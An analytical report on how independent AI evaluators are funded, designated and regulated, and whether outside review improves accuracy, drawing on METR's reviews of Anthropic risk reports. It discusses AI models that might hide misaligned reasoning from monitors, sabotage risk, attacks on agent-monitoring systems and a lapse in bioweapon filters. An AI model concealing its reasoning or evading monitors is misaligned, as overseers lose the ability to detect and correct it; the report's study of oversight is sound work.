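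A similar body for AI could take a disputed evaluation, get the model and the original test records under confidentiality, and check whether the conclusion holds. But the Six Cities reanalysis took about three years, and Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI companies release a new model every two months or so. Such a body would therefore be more useful for arguments about methods, such as whether a type of test can detect deception, than for deciding whether to trust the results for a new model.

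### Other ways to pay

Most of the alternatives are meant to take money from AI companies without letting them choose who gets it. Of the five compared in the table, the first two are proposals for AI, and the others show how an arrangement from another field might work.

| Arrangement | Who collects the money | Who assigns the evaluator | Who can stop the money | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
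| Voluntary common fund, started through the Frontier Model Forum | An independent nonprofit | The same nonprofit | Any company that stops contributing | Companies leave after a damaging report |
| Mandatory fund | A fund administrator with legal powers | A committee that the administrator engages | Lawmakers, or the public body that approves the budget | Political pressure, or an administrator too close to industry |
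| Audit oversight fees | An oversight board | Each company still hires its own auditor | Lawmakers, or the regulator that approves the budget | Auditors still want repeat business |
| Review ordered by a regulator | Nobody; the firm pays for the review | The regulator or the firm | The regulator, by not ordering reviews | The firm picks a friendly reviewer, or the regulator rarely uses its power |
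| Endowed trust | The trust | Its trustees, if someone adapted it for AI | The company cannot withdraw its gift but can refuse to add to it | The money runs out |

**A voluntary common fund** would be the quickest to start, because it needs no new law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding companies and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimated at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, choose and pay assessors for each job, and move them to another company after a set period.

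The amounts look sufficient, since even the smallest contribution would pay for at least 16 basic audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated. The harder problem is that any company could stop paying after a report it disliked. Knowing this, evaluators might avoid offending the largest contributors, even though no contributor could withhold payment for a particular job. The Forum's board of company executives should have no say in assignments.

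Kalkar and colleagues cite the International Accord as a precedent. Clothing brands that sign it pay fees on a sliding scale to fund a shared programme for making textile and garment factories safer. The Accord shows that competitors can pool money for safety, but it depends on companies choosing to sign.

**A mandatory fund** would remove that choice. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay in advance, with fees that reflect the company's size and the amount of evaluation its systems need. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

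- **Core verification** pays for ordinary evaluations.
- **A protected reserve** pays for replications, retests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators can block its use.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** provides grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that anyone can reuse.
- **Public reporting** pays for summaries of findings across many evaluations.
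- **Administration and oversight** covers the cost of running the fund, including security, appeals and financial audits.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. An allocation committee would reject inadequate plans and compare prices only among the rest. Its members would serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not pick its own. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

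This proposal resembles the Gujarat reforms. The company no longer chooses its evaluator, the money comes from a pool, and the protected reserve can pay for rechecks. The proposal also bases assignments partly on the quality of evaluators' past work, which gives them a reason to be careful without anyone having to calculate an accuracy bonus.

The main difference is that the committee would use its judgement to choose evaluators, while the Gujarat researchers used a random draw. Some judgement is unavoidable when evaluators have different skills, but it gives evaluators a reason to please the committee. If committee members thought a certain risk was exaggerated, evaluators might learn to leave it out of their plans. Drawing at random from all qualified bidders would reduce this problem.

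The plan also gives the administrator a great deal of power, because the administrator would hire the committee that assigns the original evaluator and choose the panel that reviews disputed findings. A separate body should probably choose the panel. Some of the people who wrote the plan also have an interest in it, because they work for organisations that such a fund might pay.

A government could also interfere with the fund by replacing its leaders or refusing to approve its budget. This is a realistic concern, given what happened to the American testing institute in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to insulate the body overseeing evaluators from political changes, and they would allow it to be nongovernmental. But if the fund depends on a law, legislators can still change that law.

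A compulsory levy can work, as it does for audit oversight in the United States. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's budget, and a company that doesn't pay faces legal action.

However, these fees pay for checks on auditors, not the audits themselves. Companies still hire their own auditors, who therefore have a reason to keep clients happy. An AI version could fund rechecks of evaluators' work without changing the commercial market. That would be less disruptive than a mandatory fund, but the earlier example suggests that occasional rechecks would need to be backed by heavy penalties.

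Drug companies pay a different kind of fee, which has helped fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their clinical trials since 1992. The agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell, and a company cannot apply to a rival regulator in the same country. Similar fees could fund a government institute that tests AI models, but an institute that has to ask developers for access would be in a much weaker position than the drug regulator.

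**A regulator could order a review** at the company's expense. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to pay for a review by an independent "skilled person", appointed by either the regulator or the firm. This needs no fund and lets the regulator focus on firms that seem to need scrutiny. But a firm that appoints its own reviewer can still look for a lenient one, so an AI version should leave the choice to the regulator.

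Ordered reviews would also be a poor substitute for routine testing. The regulator needs some reason to suspect a problem before ordering one, and with AI that reason may come from an evaluation that nobody has done yet. Ordered reviews would be more useful after an incident, or when the company won't answer a question raised by an evaluator's report.

**An endowed trust** protects money that a company has already given. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the contracts with the Board's members, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends one. Meta therefore can't respond to an unwelcome decision by taking the money back or dismissing the person responsible.

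But Meta has to top up the trust periodically, and a board that needs another gift has a reason to stay on good terms with the donor. A larger endowment could avoid this. The original gift averaged about $22 million a year, and a trust earning 5% a year would need around $430 million to spend that much indefinitely, and more to keep up with inflation. AI companies could afford this, especially if several contributed, but they would permanently give up their influence.

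Changing how evaluators are paid does not guarantee them access to the model. Under a voluntary fund, a developer could accept every evaluator assigned to it, then regain much of its power to choose by giving generous access to those it liked and very little to the others. To prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator make binding decisions on access and allow evaluators to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A voluntary fund could adopt the second rule immediately, and could publish each refusal of access alongside the evaluator's report.

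Voluntary arrangements sometimes become compulsory. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and became binding only when later laws required it. A common fund could follow the same path, and lawmakers would have some experience to draw on when they set the fees and rules. The fund would be most useful as a trial if companies committed their money several years in advance, so that they could not leave as soon as an evaluator found something embarrassing.

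## Laws and standards that decide who counts as an evaluator

Anyone who assigns evaluators to companies, whether by lot or by committee, needs a list of qualified ones. Until 2026, American law did little to identify them. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", so large companies tend to turn to one of a few well-known evaluators. Several states have now passed laws that could change this. Most of these laws concern independent verification organizations (IVOs).

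### How the IVO model works

An IVO is an evaluator that a public authority has vetted and approved. The procedure that Kalkar and colleagues recommend goes roughly like this:

1. The authority checks an applicant's staff, procedures and conflicts of interest, then designates it for a particular kind of work. Approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not allow an IVO to assess hacking skills.
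2. Before testing, the IVO records a plan that names the version of the system, its intended use, the test methods and the evidence the IVO needs.
3. The IVO tests the system against requirements that somebody else has set.
4. Its report separates what passed, what failed and what it could not assess for lack of information. The company and the authority get the full report, and the public gets a short statement of the scope, result and limitations.
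5. The authority reviews some of the IVO's past work and can withdraw its status.

A finding applies only to the model version and use that the IVO examined, so a new version needs a new assessment. The IVO only supplies evidence, and a regulator, court, insurer or customer decides what to do about it.

California's SB 813 lost much of its original content as it moved through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. By the summer of 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill instead had a new state commission write two standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance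 and one for best practice.

The final version has no commission or presumption, and it doesn't require the state to write safety standards for AI systems. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so the state will choose the evaluators but largely let them decide how to test AI systems.

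### The American laws compared

The table shows the main laws and proposals as of October 2026. The California rows are based on the enacted texts. The other rows come from a comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, which doesn't list an independence rule for every measure.

| Measure | Status | Is testing mandatory? | Who designates evaluators? | What independence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency | No operational or management dependence on the company; fees allowed if they don't depend on the result |
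| **California AB 1405** | Enacted September 2026 | No | Nobody; auditors register with the same agency | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity; no auditing one's own work |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Enacted May 2026 | No; a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five IVOs | Not recorded |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Not specified | "Financially independent" from frontier companies |
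| **Virginia HB 797** | Enacted April 2026 | No; a study of whether IVOs would be useful | Nobody | Not applicable |
| **Ohio HB 628** | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney General | Independence from the AI industry |
| **Great American AI Act** (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Provides for audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI | Not recorded |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, twice a year, for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce | Not recorded |

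Under a law California has enacted, the state will decide which evaluators are qualified, but developers don't have to hire them. Illinois has enacted a law that requires the largest developers to hire a "competent" auditor every year, but it names no authority to decide who is competent. A developer could satisfy the Illinois law by hiring an independent verification organization (IVO) that California has approved. But California's criteria may not appear until just before the Illinois audits begin, so there may be few approved IVOs to hire at first.

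California's other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit after January 2029 without registering. Auditors must list their qualifications, describe their procedures and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The state publishes this information, but the law doesn't require the state to test an auditor's competence first.

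A covered audit examines the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. Many tests of dangerous capabilities probably fall outside this definition, so METR and SecureBio might not have to register for much of their current work. An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework would probably count, because California already requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

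Registered auditors must tell the company about any material gaps in their access. But neither California law gives auditors a right to access or requires anyone to publish audit results. An IVO's annual report to the legislature covers its methods, governance and funding, so the public could learn how an IVO works without learning what it found.

Both federal proposals would put licensing under the Commerce Department, which is worrying given the political interference with the department's own testing institute in 2026. An administration that controlled licences could put similar pressure on private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, but the nonprofit would decide whether to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would partly protect evaluators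 from political pressure.

The Great American AI Act would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. The lawsuit protection responds to a real problem. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, argues that unclear liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. But evaluators are more likely to be careless than deliberately dishonest, and the draft would bar lawsuits over carelessness. If Congress gives evaluators this protection, it will need another way to penalise bad work.

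More laws are likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

### What the texts mean by independence

SB 813 lets IVOs accept payment from the companies they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. IVOs therefore still have an incentive to please companies that might hire them again. The agency must also consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest well enough to keep money from affecting its judgement, but this is hard to establish from an application.

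The law is stricter about other forms of dependence. The agency must consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company. This could make it harder for METR to qualify, because it refuses fees but depends on developers for computing and access. A consulting firm that charges millions and owns its computers might qualify more easily. The agency could avoid this odd outcome by defining operational dependence narrowly, or by asking how an applicant would cope if a developer withdrew its support.

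AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from auditing a system that it materially designed or operated, or a company with which it has a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might struggle to show that it is allowed to conduct a covered audit of Claude.

The rules on changing jobs are stricter for people moving from the company to the auditor than for people moving the other way. An auditor can't assign someone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit can't seek or accept a job at the company until their work on it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait another 12 months. Without that delay, someone who hopes for a job offer has a reason to please the company during the audit. Brundage and colleagues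 recommend waiting periods in both directions.

In Illinois, who can conduct the compulsory audits depends on how people interpret "financially independent". If the phrase excludes any auditor that takes a fee from a frontier company, somebody else will have to pay for the audits. If it excludes only auditors that own shares in a developer or depend heavily on its business, the rule will be close to California's.

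### What an audit is worth in court

Protection from lawsuits is an obvious reason for companies to volunteer for an audit. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass verification in Connecticut's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. California gives companies less protection, since a court there must treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant, but not as conclusive.

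The more automatically a certificate gives a company legal protection, the more reason the company has to choose a lenient evaluator. California's rule reduces this problem because the injured person can argue that the audit was poor or covered the wrong risks. The rule works only if the court can tell a good audit from a bad one, which will be difficult while there are so few accepted methods. Connecticut has the advantage that its IVOs will test against risk standards set by the state. It will also have no more than five IVOs, so officials could look closely at how each one works.

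### The European rule and its exceptions

The European Union has focused on developers' obligations rather than on licensing evaluators. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to test their models for systemic risks and to have independent outside evaluators test them too.

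The evaluators must be "adequately qualified", which means they have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code doesn't list approved evaluators, so the developer makes the first judgement about who qualifies.

A developer may do without outside evaluators in two cases:

- **The model is similar to a safe one.** The developer can show that its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that meets the Code's conditions.
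- **Nobody suitable is available.** The developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic because few organisations can do this work. But a developer could itself cause a shortage of willing evaluators by offering too little time or poor access, or by setting unreasonable limits on publication. A public list of designated evaluators would make that harder, since a regulator could ask those on the list why they had turned the work down.

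It isn't clear how much the European rules will affect models sold elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two opposing views. One is that the Code will become a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market is expensive. The other is that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give only European customers the full documentation. The second possibility matters more for outside evaluation, because people in other countries would benefit from any fixes an evaluator prompted but might never see the report.

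### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have none but still matter as markets or rule-makers. They recorded individual provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and the reporting of serious incidents, using rules and strategies in place by the end of July 2026.

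Sixteen of these jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Almost everywhere in the sample, the law therefore leaves developers to decide whether to test, what to test and whom to invite.

Many of these countries have set up bodies that can study models, but almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample has the power to act on what it finds. A worrying result leads to action only if the developer or another authority chooses to respond. About four in five of the institutions responsible for the rules got their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue. They mostly supervise businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, rather than the companies that train it.

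This is partly because a country has little bargaining power over a company that trains its models abroad. It could still make outside evaluation a condition of selling to its government or its banks, and several countries might accept the same evaluator's report. The paper is a working draft and its dataset is still changing, but small corrections are unlikely to close the wide gap between writing about evaluation and requiring it. The gap may narrow soon, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the sample.

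### What designation can check

An authority that wanted to approve evaluators today could check their technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field and documented quality controls, all of which Kalkar and colleagues list. It could also check for conflicts of interest and weak cybersecurity. These checks would probably exclude impostors and careless firms, which would help customers who now rely on online profiles and word of mouth.

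Official status would not show that an evaluator's tests work. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's authors, told Fathom that in "a hundred percent" of her evaluation work she has to help the client define good performance, because there are no clear standards. Two independent verification organizations (IVOs) could pass the same product using different definitions, and their official status would hide the difference. The credit-rating agencies that overrated mortgage securities before 2008 also had government designation, which did not make their methods sound.

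Proficiency tests would measure evaluators' performance directly by recording how often they find a danger planted in a model. Forensic laboratories already use proficiency tests, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisations that run them.

Proficiency tests are a practical way to identify poor evaluators, but a slow way to identify excellent ones. Suppose an evaluator misses 30% of planted dangers. It has a 34% chance of finding all of them in a set of three, but less than a 3% chance in a set of ten, so ten trials would expose most evaluators this weak. An evaluator that misses only 10% has a 35% chance of a perfect score in ten trials, and it would take 29 trials to bring that below 5%. If each trial took one to two weeks, as a standard evaluation does at the UK institute, 29 trials would occupy a team for 29 to 58 weeks. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence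 that an evaluator can find flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

**Inspection of past work** would catch other problems. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the authority examine some evaluations at random, along with those that had serious consequences or led to credible complaints. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An IVO that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its designation.

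California has some of what it needs to detect lenient audits. Registered auditors must keep the evidence behind each covered audit for ten years, and the agency can investigate complaints. But neither law requires routine inspections. A system that relies on complaints will tend to miss leniency, because a company is unlikely to complain about a generous report and outsiders may never see it.

Inspectors can find a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but they may share the evaluator's mistaken faith in a method. Somebody also has to study the methods themselves. Other fields do this in different ways:

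- Forensic scientists review the published evidence for a technique, including the conditions in which it fails.
- Drug companies provide data to show that a laboratory procedure is suitable for its purpose.
- Nuclear engineers compare a computer model's predictions about reactor accidents with experimental results.

The nuclear comparison is the most instructive for AI, because nobody can cause a catastrophe to check whether a test would have predicted it. Researchers can sometimes check a smaller step, such as whether models that score well on a virology quiz also help people more in a supervised laboratory study. Until more of this research exists, Kalkar and colleagues want standards bodies to separate what evaluators can already measure reliably from what they can't, and to add requirements as methods improve. An IVO would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question.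 This seems right, although it will disappoint companies that have paid for an audit and learn that its main question can't be answered yet.

### Whose questions come first

Kalkar and colleagues object that lawmakers are building the IVO system around a few companies and the worst imaginable harms. In one survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its business. Those organisations need to know whether a particular tool works for their staff and customers. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants learns little about unfair rejections from a test of whether the model can help build a weapon.

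The objection fits the compulsory measures well, because Illinois's audits and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a bill that Anthropic has offered to lawmakers, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. A biased hiring tool could treat thousands of people unfairly without coming near that threshold. The objection fits the voluntary laws less well, because Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems more generally and California's definition of an IVO isn't limited to catastrophic risks.

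The usual reply is that the largest risks justify the first mandates. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed.

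There is a good case for starting with catastrophic risks. Society can't reverse a pandemic the way an employer can reconsider a job application. Few companies build models that could cause harm on that scale, so a small number of evaluators could cover them all. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to consider how severe and how reversible a harm is when they decide which systems need an IVO, and both criteria favour starting with these risks.

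The public can also find some everyday harms without special access. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. The public should not have to discover a model's skill with pathogens this way. Other everyday harms are well hidden. When Michigan's state auditor asked for data on the algorithm behind the state's unemployment insurance, the agency relied on an outside developer to supply it and failed to provide credible and complete records. Each claimant could see only one decision, and even the official auditor could not properly examine the system. Evaluators need a legal right of access in cases like this as much as they do for frontier models.

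Both sides have something to gain, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Chowdhury's company sells evaluation services to ordinary businesses, which would buy more of them under a broader mandate. Anthropic already works with outside evaluators, so a rule requiring its rivals to do the same would burden it relatively little.

The reply justifies putting catastrophic risks first, but not leaving everything else until later. Covering more harms also doesn't require auditing more companies. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would concentrate on frontier developers and still cover problems such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm. Illinois could add these problems to its annual audits of the same companies.

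Early decisions about whom to consult could be hard to reverse, because evaluators will hire and train people for the work the first rules create. California's working groups, which will advise on the criteria for IVOs, must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. Consumer groups and unions are only on a longer list of those the agency should consult "as appropriate", though the agency could easily invite them into the working groups too.

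Everyday uses of AI are also the best place to test whether evaluation methods work. A hiring tool may make thousands of decisions a year, so within months researchers could compare an IVO's predictions with what happened to real applicants. Connecticut's pilot could begin collecting this evidence if the state tracks how the systems its IVOs approve perform and publishes the results.

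## Whether outside evaluation makes results more accurate

Finding competent, independent evaluators is worth the trouble only if they catch things that developers miss or leave out. They clearly do sometimes, but the quality of the evidence varies widely. The strongest evidence comes from cases where a developer corrected a particular statement because an outsider questioned it. A flaw that an outsider finds and the developer confirms is nearly as strong. If the two only disagree about the size of a risk, there is usually no way to tell who is right. If they agree, the outsider may have made the result more believable without making it more accurate.

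### Coverage of social impacts

Outsiders study some subjects that developers neglect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared how 186 reports published by developers alongside their models and 248 third-party sources covered subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour. They also interviewed developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and performance differences between groups more broadly and more rigorously.

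Part of this gap arises because a researcher who publishes a study of bias has chosen that subject, while a developer's report has to cover everything about a new model. But that doesn't explain why developers' coverage of bias got worse. A reader who relies on system cards, where about two-thirds of the tests are internal, will miss much of what outsiders have found.

Outsiders can't fill every gap in what developers disclose. Anyone with access to a model can send it a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether its advice changes, but querying it won't reveal how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled violent content. Reuel and colleagues found that developers, who alone can report these facts with authority, give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule.

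This is good evidence that outside evaluators make the overall picture more complete. We can infer little from it about whether their results are more accurate, because comparing accuracy would require outside evaluators and developers to measure the same thing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to answering that question. In the risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In its reviews, METR lists what it saw and what it objected to, and sometimes records what Anthropic changed in response.

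The table covers four of the reviews. For the third, METR's overall verdict comes from a summary by thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

| Review | What METR saw | Its view of the risk | Main objection | What Anthropic removed from METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2025**, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers, one formal staff interview | Low | The models might conceal simple kinds of bad reasoning | Nothing |
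| **May 2026**, automated research | Internal documents, the questions in a staff survey, written answers | Very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish this | Nothing |
| **20 October 2026**, misaligned behaviour | The internal risk report only | Low | Anthropic's methods | Nothing |
| **5 November 2026**, automated research | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Low | Anthropic's models may already have crossed its early warning threshold | Most of the most informative evidence, from an assessment METR published alongside the review |

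The 2025 review contains the clearest correction. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a catastrophe. One reason it gave was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. How far a model's written reasoning can be trusted depends on how the model was trained. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down but still act on them.

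METR asked Anthropic how much pressure of this kind it had put on the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This is strong evidence because the mistake concerned a fact that mattered to the argument, and the company could have found it without help but did so only when an outsider asked a second time. METR's questions seem to have improved the rest of the report too. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. Anthropic's own stress-testing team was reviewing the report at the same time, so some of these improvements might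 have happened anyway.

METR's main remaining disagreement is much weaker evidence that outside evaluation makes results more accurate. METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that Opus 4 was doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts. Nobody has shown whether this was happening.

The May 2026 review found a misreported result. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the key question, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

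Five of them at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up with all five, but one never directly answered the question. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

One miscounted answer makes little difference, but the survey had worse problems. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would therefore have ticked the same box as sixteen who saw no chance. Employees could also see from the title and introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted the answers because its own trials of AI tools had made it sceptical that people can judge how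 much AI affects their work.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely for other reasons. Its own tests suggested this, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The review therefore didn't change the conclusion, but it showed that Anthropic's main argument for it was poor. This matters because such an imprecise survey might have been equally reassuring about a more dangerous model.

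METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it stood and one of the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. METR (2026) had done the same in March with a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. This practice lets readers see what changed between versions, and other evaluators could easily copy it.

### The omission METR did not look for

Anthropic's February 2026 report also had two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review them and says it lacks expertise in that field. In August, Anthropic disclosed that the February report had missed something important.

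The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging, so nobody would have noticed a dangerous request at the time.

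Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and staff read 62 that looked risky and had no obvious explanation, plus a sample of 30 from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and wrote that other problems of this kind were now more likely.

The developer itself disclosed the largest known omission in these reports. It is unclear whether a reviewer with the right expertise would have found it earlier. The February report left out the contractor platforms entirely, and a reviewer who works from a report can easily overlook what its writers forgot. To find the omission, someone would have had to ask for a list of every place where Claude ran without filters.

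In August, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft risk report misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described the report as largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an especially informative incident. This review was not independent, but the model could compare the report with the company's records, which METR could not do when it reviewed part of the same report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal report.

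### Anthropic's research speed

METR had far more access for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's main index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

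This is close to Anthropic's own figure. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a recent Anthropic system card put the ratio at about 1.7, and that adding newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. An outsider without access to those models could not have made this update. But the index is Anthropic's, and 1.7 is well within METR's margin of error, so METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic had already published.

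The assessment also shows why the choice of measure matters. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A large rise in personal productivity could produce a modest rise in the pace of a whole company's progress, but a reader who saw only the employees' estimates would still get a very different impression from one who saw only the index.

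METR and Anthropic differed more on what the evidence meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside opinion is especially useful here because a company has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed its own threshold.

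The public can't check that opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could help rivals go faster. He accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

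### Could a dishonest developer pass?

A developer that wanted to mislead these reviewers could probably have done so. In 2025 METR tried to guard against false answers from Anthropic by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for training between earlier models and Opus 4. In May 2026 METR saw only summaries of the conversations in which employees revised their survey answers.

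The reviews mostly tested Anthropic's reasoning, using facts that Anthropic supplied, so they are good at finding honest mistakes and weak arguments but much less likely to find an unmentioned training run or a withheld document. METR found no sign that Anthropic was lying. Anthropic also volunteered that its first answer about training was wrong, which a company planning to deceive its reviewers would be unlikely to do.

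### Flaws that developers fixed

An outsider's successful attack on a safeguard is much harder to dispute. According to the CEPA commentary mentioned earlier, the UK AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before the release of GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed them all. METR staff, joined once by a colleague from Redwood Research, have also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI each use to monitor their agents, and found new vulnerabilities in both.

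These findings are strong evidence that outsiders find real flaws, because a developer can repeat a successful attack and see that it works. They are weaker evidence of how much outsiders add. OpenAI's own testers might have found some of the GPT-5 vulnerabilities a few weeks later, and the public doesn't know how serious each one was or how many OpenAI's testers had already found without help.

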